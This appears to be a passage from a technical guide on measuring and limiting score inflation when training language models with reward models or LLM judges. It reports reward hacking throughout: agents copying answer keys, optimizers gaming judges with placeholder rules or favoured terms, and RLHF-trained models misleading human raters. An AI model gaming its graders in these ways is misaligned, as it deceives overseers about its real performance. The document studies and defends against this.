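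A faulty test case exposed the copying. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent working honestly from the contract would do that, but the copying agents did and passed. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In Wahi's system, the models that propose changes never see the reserved cases, and the program that coordinates them reads only the overall pass rate.

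The team should also decide in advance which checkpoint it will score, which comparison it will report, and how it will count refusals, ties and verdicts that its software can't parse. Unparseable verdicts determined the result of one of Wahi's experiments. An optimizer replaced a judge's scoring rules with a placeholder, and the judge began to write text that the evaluation software couldn't parse, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. These constant 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best.

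Finally, the team decides how often it will run the evaluation. Once, on a finished model, is best.

### Choosing a reference measure

| Reference measure | Cost per answer | Independence from an LLM filter | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing once it exists | High | Wrong keys; right answers in an unexpected form; right answers by wrong reasoning |
| Executed tests | Computing time, plus the work of writing them | High, if the filter used different tests | Wrong programs that pass a small set of tests |
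| Human raters | A few dollars | Fairly high, but reward models learn from human preferences | Too little time; convincing wrong answers; disagreement |
| LLM judge of another lineage | Usually cents or less | Unknown until someone tests it | Errors shared with the filter |
| Reward model trained on separate preference data | Very little to run, but it uses up preference data | Low | Same annotators, and often the same base model |

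Grading against an answer key isn't affected by style, so it is usually the best choice where questions have one checkable answer. But mistakes in the key can do damage. In one of Wahi's compliance projects, a bug in the software that imported reviewers' labels marked some violations as acceptable. The optimizer then deleted correct rules about tax clauses from the agent's instructions, because deleting them made the agent agree better with the wrong labels.

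An answer key also checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the right option through bad reasoning or luck, as in STaR. If the target quality includes sound reasoning, someone has to read a sample of the solutions whose answers match the key.

An LLM judge can score thousands of answers for the price of a few dozen human ratings. Before relying on one, the team needs to test it for errors it shares with the filter. If answers can be matched exactly, the team can also have the judge solve each question before scoring answers to it. The need for these checks makes the judge more useful for extending a small set of human ratings than for replacing them.

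### How far to trust human raters

When graders disagree, people usually make the final decision, but training can make a model's mistakes harder for them to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, would approve. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program.

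| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The raters used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't getting lazier. They checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, and wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

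The training was badly flawed, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the start of the passage, which was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. When the researchers fixed both problems, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model.

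Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Their results cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces such a model, and they think the original effects are inflated. But the original raters did accept more of that model's wrong answers, so people can share a reward model's weaknesses. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model misled raters far less often.

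The false-positive rates from before training matter at least as much to anyone planning an evaluation. Even then, raters accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to the reading questions. This isn't surprising, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word-pieces), too much to read carefully in three minutes. Raters need enough time to check an answer properly. To measure how often raters are misled, a team can choose questions it already knows the answers to and include the trained model's wrong answers among those the raters grade.

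### Splitting the preference data

An older idea is to train two reward models on different data and reserve one for evaluation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their human preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained language models of seven sizes against the reward models from the first half and scored them with those from the second. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but in every case the second eventually fell below the first.

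A gap like this is good evidence that training has started to exploit the first reward model. The lack of a gap is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the two halves of the data come from the same annotators working under the same instructions, and the reward models start from similar language models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that both reward models may fail in the same way, and describe human comparisons as the rigorous but slower test.

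They also give an example of what a shared failure could look like. Of two answers to a question about American presidential elections, one admits to not knowing, and the other claims to have searched the web and then gives the wrong number of electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the second answer. Training them on the other half of the data would probably not have helped, since neither half contained human-written answers like it.

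Suppose that, of the error variance of 0.36 in the normal model, 0.12 comes from the particular preference pairs and 0.24 from the annotators and the underlying language model. Selecting the best of 16 responses with one reward model inflates that model's score by 0.64. The second reward model shares the 0.24, so its score is inflated by 0.42, and the gap between the two scores shows only a third of the inflation in the first. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found real cases of reward hacking that ensembles of reward models did not prevent, even when the members differed in their initial training as well as their fine-tuning.

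Splitting the data also has a price, because each reward model learns from fewer examples. That makes the filter itself less accurate.

Meta made a similar check for *Llama 2* in 2023. It used its newest reward models to compare versions of the model during development. It also checked those reward models against a more general one trained on public preference data, and found that the two had not diverged. Meta then had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts, and its reward models' scores matched their ratings well.

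But the size of Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than it had under Meta's own reward models. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT, they preferred Llama 2 in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which leaves about 32.5% for ChatGPT. The human comparison used different prompts, none of them about coding or reasoning, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who used only the reward models would have claimed a clear lead when human raters found almost none.

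The human evaluation was noisy. Agreement between raters in *Llama 2* ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest when the models were similar in quality, which is when a developer most needs a reliable result.

### When the filtering grader can also evaluate

A separate grader is unnecessary if the questions are new and the filtering grader makes almost no mistakes on the trained model's outputs. If 40% of those outputs are wrong, a test suite that accepts one wrong program in a thousand would add only 0.04 points to the score. An LLM judge that accepts one wrong answer in ten would add 4 points, as large as many reported gains.

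A program that checks formal proofs meets this condition, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. If the model also writes the statement, it can write an easier one and prove that instead, so the statements need to come from another source or someone needs to review them.

Test suites are harder to judge. A developer can sample the trained model's programs that the suite accepted, run them on additional tests that include large and unusual inputs, and count how many programs fail. The developer should also check whether the suite rejects correct programs.

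### How a held-out grader wears out

Each decision a team bases on a held-out score makes the next score less trustworthy. Using that score to pick the best of ten checkpoints is best-of-n selection with checkpoints as the candidates. The grader is then no longer independent of the chosen checkpoint, even if it scores that checkpoint on new questions.

Prompt tuning can make a grader unreliable even faster. One of Wahi's optimizers found that a judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain technical terms, and rewrote an agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems in the documents.

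The same thing can happen when a team tunes the judge instead of the model. Wahi adjusted a code-quality judge's instructions on a small set of software directories until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On all 54 directories, they matched 51.9% of the time. The paper describes the small set as 15 directories in one place and 10 cases in another. If the 54 directories include the small set, agreement on the rest was between 41% and 45%.

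Luck can account for much of a gap that size. If a judge's true agreement is about 50%, its measured agreement on 15 items has a standard error of 13 points. The best of ten equally good versions would then appear to agree about 20 points more than it really does, if their errors were independent. People had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on those scores had labeled the other 39, so the gap may also have arisen because the judge agreed less with that model than with people.

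Small holdouts can also give false reassurance. On Wahi's largest task, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, which Wahi considers unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied how to reuse a holdout safely in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated an analyst trying to predict random labels from 10,000 columns of random numbers, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. The analyst kept the columns that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. No method can predict these labels with more than 50% accuracy, but the measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets because the analyst had used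 the holdout to choose the columns.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For each question, the program compares the training and holdout results. If the two are close (within about 4 points in the simulation), it returns only the training result. If not, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results. In the simulation, this prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

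A team can apply the principle by having one person keep the held-out scores and tell the others only whether the held-out gain is within, say, three points of the gain on the development grader. The guarantee that Dwork and colleagues prove covers chance differences between samples but not a grader's systematic errors. Russo and Zou's bound can cover both if σ is the standard deviation of the grader's total error in a model's average score. A yes-or-no reply carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so the bias is at most 1.2σ after one reply and 2.4σ after four. Those limits are loose, but they show why a few yes-or-no replies are safer than a running list of exact scores.

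### Why agreement on a fixed test set is a poor guide

Researchers usually choose a judge by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether the judges that do best on such a set also train the best models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for pairs of Reddit stories, treated it as the reference, and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of the smaller judges named the better story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model.

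The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the immediate judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in the reference judge's ratings. Similarly, a version of one judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of the test pairs trained a better story writer than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

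In one run that trained a story writer with a reasoning judge, that judge's Elo rating of the writer rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over the last 140 steps, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor beats another. The training judge's ratings imply that the final model would beat the one from 140 steps earlier about 72% of the time, while the reference judge's imply that it would lose about 85% of the time. The ratings diverged even though the two judges had agreed on about 83% of the test pairs.

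The test pairs were human-written stories, and a judge's accuracy on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on stories from a model trained with that judge. Raychev and colleagues studied judges as trainers, so their results don't directly show which judge would make the best final evaluator. But a grader used for evaluation must also score outputs that training has changed in this way. A team that has no trained model yet can test candidate judges on the untrained model's answers that the filter scored highest.

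The advantage of the immediate judges is less certain. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the reference judge was itself an immediate judge from the same model family, so it may have favored models trained by judges like itself. Another judge compared some of the stories and chose those from the immediate judges' models in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint of a model trained with an immediate judge began with the same line. Judges comparing two answers to one prompt are unlikely to notice this fault. If variety is part of the target quality, the evaluation has to compare answers across prompts.

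### A plan for a team with $6,000

Suppose a small team wants to improve a model that answers questions about technical documents. It has 5,000 questions and $6,000 for human ratings. It plans to sample 16 answers per question, keep the one that judge A scores highest, and fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a three-minute reading judgment and up to $9 for a ten-minute program check, so $6 is a reasonable assumption for a rating that takes ten minutes with an answer and its source document. At that rate, the team can afford 1,000 ratings.

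Before any filtering, the team divides the questions by source document into 3,600 for training, 400 for development and 1,000 sealed. A colleague who isn't working on the model keeps the sealed questions where neither the team nor its software can open them.

| Use of the ratings | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidate judges before filtering | 150 | $900 |
| Final comparison: 300 sealed questions, answers from two models | 600 | $3,600 |
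| Second opinion on a random quarter of those answers | 150 | $900 |
| Known wrong answers, to measure how often raters are misled | 60 | $360 |
| Third opinion where two raters disagree | 40 | $240 |

The first 150 ratings cover the untrained model's answers to development questions. Judge A rated half of these answers highly and half poorly. The team runs several judges from other developers on the same answers and rules out any that tend to accept the same wrong answers as judge A. From the rest, the team picks judge B as the development grader, which it can use as often as it likes to compare checkpoints and prompts, and sets judge C aside until the end.

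The team then writes down its analysis plan. The main result will be the difference between the untrained and final models in the share of answers that people rate correct. Refusals and answers that the software can't read count as not correct. The team will also report refusals and answer length for each main type of question. It uses judge B to choose the final checkpoint before anyone opens the sealed questions.

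At the end, the colleague has both models answer all 1,000 sealed questions. Judge C scores every answer, and people rate the answers to a random 300 of the questions without knowing which model wrote them. The same batches include the 60 known wrong answers, which the final model gave to development questions whose correct answers the team had already established.

With 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is no more than about 4 points, so the team can detect a gain of ten points but not a gain of three. The human ratings also show whether judge C accepts more wrong answers from the final model than from the untrained one. If it doesn't, the team can use its scores on the other 700 questions to make the estimate more precise.

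If the result is disappointing and the team goes back to training, the 300 rated questions become development questions. For its next claim, the team will need 300 of the remaining sealed questions and another $3,600 for the main comparison. If it has used judge C's verdicts to decide what to change, it will also need a new held-out judge.

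## Choosing how hard to filter and when to stop

A held-out evaluation shows how much of a gain is real, but only after the developer has filtered the data and trained the model. Developers can keep the inflation small by choosing carefully how strictly to filter, how many rounds to run, which graders to use and when to stop.

### How much selection the preference data can support

A reward model trained on few comparisons makes more mistakes, so it makes sense to select less strictly with it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much less. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and lets the KL divergence from the original model reach at most K nats, then:

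gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It represents how much comparisons made for some prompts help with others.

The part with K is the same kind of limit as Mroueh's. The part with M comes from counting the answers in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. In this model the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the developer can do no better than find the best of the relevant ones. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), stricter selection can't raise the limit. The paper therefore recommends letting K grow in step with log(pM).

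To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, then used each for best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true gain across all values of n.

The highest gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, lowered R² to about 0.95 to 0.96. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and for the smallest reward model the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It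 also tested only selection among existing samples and did not train a model on the results.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 comparisons and guesses that p is 0.05. Then 2pM is 2,000, and K should be at most log 2,001, or 7.6 nats. This limit corresponds to keeping one answer in 2,001, or to best-of-n with n around 5,400. If p is really 0.001, the limit falls to 3.7 nats and n falls to about 110. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized quantity and don't estimate it, so the formula can't give a developer a reliable n.

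Even if p were known, the range would still be wide, because the gain they prove achievable depends on log(p√(2M)) instead. With p = 0.05, that is 2.3 nats, equivalent to a top-10% filter.

The formula is more useful for adjusting a setting that already works. Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.69 nats to the limit, so n can roughly double. But the maximum gain rises only from 3.90σ to 4.07σ, which may not justify collecting 20,000 more comparisons. The formula can't be used for an LLM judge that works from a prompt, because there is no M.

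### Measuring the best n or threshold

A developer with a cheap reference measure can find a good n directly. The developer samples N answers to each prompt, has the filtering grader rank them, and scores all of them with the reference measure. One set of samples is then enough to estimate the quality of best-of-n for every n up to N:

expected quality = Σ Qᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

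Qᵢ is the reference score of the answer that the filtering grader ranks i-th from the bottom, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The grader picks the top-ranked answer in three of them, the next in two and the third in one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

This method needs a reference score for every answer. For 64 answers to each of 100 prompts, human ratings at $6 each would cost $38,400, so the method is practical mainly with an answer key, a test suite or a strong judge. It measures only the selected answers, and a model trained on them may not improve as much.

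The best threshold for a pass/fail filter can differ between models and between sets of questions. Yue and Vance tried three thresholds for the Qwen3.5 judge and scored the trained models by their actual correctness, out of 100, with half credit for "I don't know". Stricter thresholds raised Qwen's score on one set of questions from 50.2 at the default to 54.7 when the judge accepted half of the untrained model's answers, and to 60.6 when it accepted 35%. The same changes lowered Llama's score on another set from 81.7 to 74.3 and then 69.0. The untrained Llama was right on more than 60% of those questions, so a judge that accepted only 35% of its answers had to reject many right ones.

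A sensible starting point is to accept about as many answers as are correct, which a developer can estimate from a small labeled sample. At that setting, Llama models trained with the Gemma and OLMo judges refused only 3% and 7% of questions about former-state capitals they had known, compared with 91% and 89% at the stricter 35% setting. The Qwen3.5 and Mistral judges caused losses of about 40% even at the looser setting, so the developer still needs to check for lost categories.

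### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also filter with several reward models at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (a constant times the variance of the five scores).

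Suppose all five reward models give answer A a 5, and they give answer B scores of 10, 5, 4, 4 and 3. B ranks higher by average score, 5.2 to 5, but A ranks higher by lowest score, 5 to 3. A also ranks higher if we subtract 0.5 times the variance from each average, because B's variance of 6.16 lowers its score to 2.1, while A's stays at 5. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty keeps a single reward model's overly high score from deciding the result.

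Coste and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores and reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles reached final true scores about 75% higher than a single reward model did. The true score never fell as n grew with the lowest score or the penalty, but it eventually fell with the plain average. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty then prevented it without visibly reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the improvement.

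Four or five members were enough. This requires about five times as much fine-tuning and scoring, but no additional answer generation.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles built from the same language model with ensembles built from different ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one. It did so 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble built from the same language model, and 90% with an ensemble built from different ones.

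But reinforcement learning still exploited faults that every ensemble member shared. About half of the helpful assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and less specific. Coste and colleagues could easily have missed faults like these, because they used a reward model as the ground truth.

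Training several language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, such as putting several scoring heads on one model or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Ensemble members that share a base model are likely to share more of its errors.

### More rounds and different graders

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that retraining the reward model in each round makes repeating the cycle safer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a larger reward model as the ground truth. The harm from over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original model each time was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the model could improve. The main drawback of retraining is that every round needs a new batch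 of labels. Without new labels, one round may be best, as human raters found for ReST's translations.

Alternating between two existing graders takes fewer resources. Direct evidence on this seems to be lacking, but the normal model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose a developer runs two rounds of best-of-16 with graders like the one in the running example, and the graders' errors are independent.

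| Graders used | Gain in quality | Inflation in one grader's score | Gradings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one in both rounds | 2.26 | 0.32 | 1 |
| A different one in each round | 2.26 | 0.16 | 1 |
| The average of both in both rounds | 2.50 | 0.18 | 2 |

Alternating halves the inflation without extra grading, and averaging gives more quality for the same ratio of inflation to gain. Both methods work less well if the graders share errors. If their systematic errors have a correlation of 0.5, alternating leaves an inflation of 0.24. With either method, the developer needs a third grader for the reported score.

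### Changing the rubric at every step

When an LLM judge marks answers against a rubric, the model can learn a shortcut that satisfies a criterion and use it in every answer. *Rubric Dropout* shows how much harm this can do. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and also scored the model with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On new questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

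The remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. An answer that relies on one criterion has an advantage only when that criterion is kept, while an answer that is better in many ways does well with almost any selection. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition.

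The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, at the peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out half of the criteria raised the average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score 17 points above its late average. For a developer who stops at the right time, leaving out half of the criteria adds at most about 2 points. Nearly every result comes from a single training run.

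The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half of the criteria left out, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected still made up 37% of all criteria, compared with 40% without dropout. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a worse average late in training than leaving out none. The method also can't make up for anything missing from the full rubric.

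A refinement leaves out similar criteria as a group, so that a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late average by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The basic method needs no extra calls to the judge, and the refinement adds only a one-time grouping of the criteria.

### When to stop

The filtering grader's own score is almost useless for deciding when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the grader's score was highest at the last checkpoint or within one check of it, even in runs where the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier.

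A step count from an earlier run isn't a much better guide to when to stop. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge, such as a preference for self-praise, and found that models began to exploit them at very different times. According to *SimHack* (2026), the timing depends on the whole training setup, and a model that rarely exploits the grader at first can still learn to do so quickly.

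Checking a sample of outputs with a held-out grader at regular intervals is more reliable. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as the training judge, but it doesn't need to grade everything. If training uses 2,000 gradings per step and a judge that costs 20 times as much grades 200 answers every 20 steps, the grading bill rises by only 10%.

Random variation can make a score dip at a single check, so the developer needs a rule for when a change counts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) checks 200 outputs every 10 steps and measures the share that are wrong in a particular way but accepted by the judge. It says exploitation has begun when this share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row. Measuring the rise from the start keeps the judge's initial errors from being counted as exploitation. For a share near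 10%, the difference between two samples of 200 has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single 5-point rise could easily be chance.

A held-out judge sometimes detects no problem because there is none. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, and GPT-4o's independent ratings rose along with the training reward. After step 1,500 the ratings slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5, so the main reason to stop was to save computing time. But a held-out LLM judge can also miss a real problem, as gpt-oss-120b did when the models trained by Liu and colleagues learned to mislead it.

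Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. At each check, the model receives 300 questions along with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The same model then calculates how probable it finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

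For example, if an answer averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, its gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the model learns to write the same answers with or without the rubric. The comparison is useful because the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. In the two runs with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers well throughout training, and far above the answers the model wrote without the rubric.

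The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four runs. In further tests with the weak judge on medical questions, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and the gap peaked 75 steps early for the 32-billion-parameter model. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45–1.81% below when choosing by the training judge's score. Stopping late did little harm in these three runs, so they don't show how well the gap would work in a case like the science run in *Rubric Dropout*.

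Each check requires generating 3,000 answers and calculating their probabilities twice. The signal also requires a written rubric and can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

A developer who can afford a held-out judge should save a checkpoint at every check, and stop when that judge's score has fallen twice in a row while the filtering grader's score has risen. The developer can then read some outputs from the checkpoint before the fall and go back to it. The self-internalization gap is a reasonable substitute when a strong judge is too expensive to run often.

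These measures limit score inflation but don't show how much remains, so a held-out evaluation is still necessary. The reported score can't come from a judge that was used to choose the stopping point.

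## Measuring the inflation and correcting the reported score

A developer who suspects that the gain from training on filtered data is inflated can train a control model, pair every filter with every grader, or label some of the model's outputs. Labeling usually costs the most, but only labels can reveal an error that all the graders share.

### A control trained on random data

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when nobody filters the data, because the model may learn a tidier format or a more suitable length from almost any set of examples. To separate this effect from the filter's, the developer trains a control model with the same settings on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool. If the filter kept the best answer to each prompt, the control is trained on one random answer to each prompt.

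Suppose the filtering grader gives the untrained model 64, the control 70 and the filtered model 78. Filtering then accounts for 8 points of the 14-point gain over the untrained model. It can't have inflated the score by more than 8 points unless it also made the answers worse. If the filtered model had scored only 1 point above the control, there would be little to investigate.

The control can't show how much of the 8 points is real. In Gulcehre and colleagues' translation experiment, the round without filtering served as a control, and filtering accounted for 5.9 of the 6.9 points gained after one Grow step. They needed human raters to show that the metric's later gains were unreliable.

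### Crossing filters with graders

The developer can also filter the same pool with a second grader, B, train another model on the result, and have both graders score all the models on the same new questions. Here are some invented scores:

| Training data | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70 | 68 |
| Filtered by A | 78 | 73 |
| Filtered by B | 74 | 77 |

Grader A scores its own model 4 points above B's model, and grader B scores its own model 4 points above A's, so the average own-grader advantage is 4 points. If S_AB is the score that grader B gives the model filtered by A, then:

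own-grader advantage = ½ × [(S_AA − S_BA) + (S_BB − S_AB)]

Averaging the two comparisons cancels any real difference between the models. If A's filter had produced answers that were 3 points better, A's model would score 81 and 76. The two differences would be 7 and 1, and their average would still be 4. The average also stays the same if one grader is stricter with every model.

Compared with the control, filtering with a grader raised the trained model's score from that grader by an average of 8.5 points and its score from the other grader by 4.5 points. About half of the gain therefore also appears in the second grader's scores.

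The graders may agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose both overrate long answers, and both filters teach the models to write longer ones, which adds 3 points to all four of the filtered models' scores. Those 3 points cancel when one score is subtracted from another, so the own-grader advantage is 4 points although the inflation is 7. The 3 points look like a real improvement over the control, whose answers did not get longer.

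Zhou's results on school mathematics show that a judge with no part in training can still share many of the training judge's errors. One such judge, Gemma, accepted 76% of the Qwen model's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. Those error rates imply that Gemma's pass rate rose by about 12 points, compared with about 20 for the judge that supplied the training signal. Accuracy had not improved, so scoring with Gemma would still have shown more than half of the false gain.

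The result also depends on which graders the developer pairs. If the graders use different scales, the developer can divide each difference by that grader's gain over the control. In Pombal and colleagues' translation experiment, this gives an average advantage of about 14% of the gain for COMETKiwi and MetricX, but about 57% for COMETKiwi and xCOMET.

The developer can get a standard error by calculating the advantage separately for each question. If the advantage has a standard deviation of 20 points across 400 questions, its average has a standard error of 1 point. This standard error doesn't include chance differences between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

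### Labeling the trained model's outputs

To find errors that the graders share, the developer draws a random sample of the trained model's answers to new questions and labels them with a reference measure, regardless of the grader's scores. The share of right answers in the sample is by itself an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Adding the grader's scores on many more answers can sometimes make the estimate more precise.

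The older method takes the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate and solves it for accuracy. With t again the share of right answers the grader accepts and f its false-positive rate:

accuracy = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The pass/fail grader in the first example accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for a pass rate of 66%. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%, the true share of right answers.

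The uncertainty comes from the pass rate and from both error rates. If p is the pass rate on n answers, A is the estimated accuracy, and the labeled sample contains m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers, then:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − A)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + A² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add a small correction for small samples.

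Prediction-powered inference measures how much the grader overstates accuracy on a labeled sample and subtracts that from its pass rate on unlabeled answers. Suppose the grader passes 67% of 2,000 unlabeled answers. In a separate random sample of 300 labeled answers, it passes 65%, but only 59% are right. The grader overstates accuracy by 6 points, so the estimated accuracy is 67 − 6 = 61%.

A refinement called PPI++ makes less use of a poor grader:

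accuracy = share right in the labeled sample + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled answers − pass rate on labeled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The developer chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, which here is about 0.56 and gives an estimate of 60.1%.

The table compares the methods for a grader with these error rates and a true accuracy of 60%. The last column assumes an unlimited supply of unlabeled answers.

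| Method | Standard error with 300 labels and 2,000 unlabeled answers | Labels needed for an interval of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.8 points | about 370 |
| Formula with t and f | 4.0 points | about 590 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 points | about 270 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points | about 230 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the formula with t and f. It also proves that for right-or-wrong labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the most efficient estimator that makes no further assumptions.

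For PPI++ with plenty of unlabeled answers, the sample size is:

labels needed = (1.96/h)² × A(1 − A) × (1 − r²)

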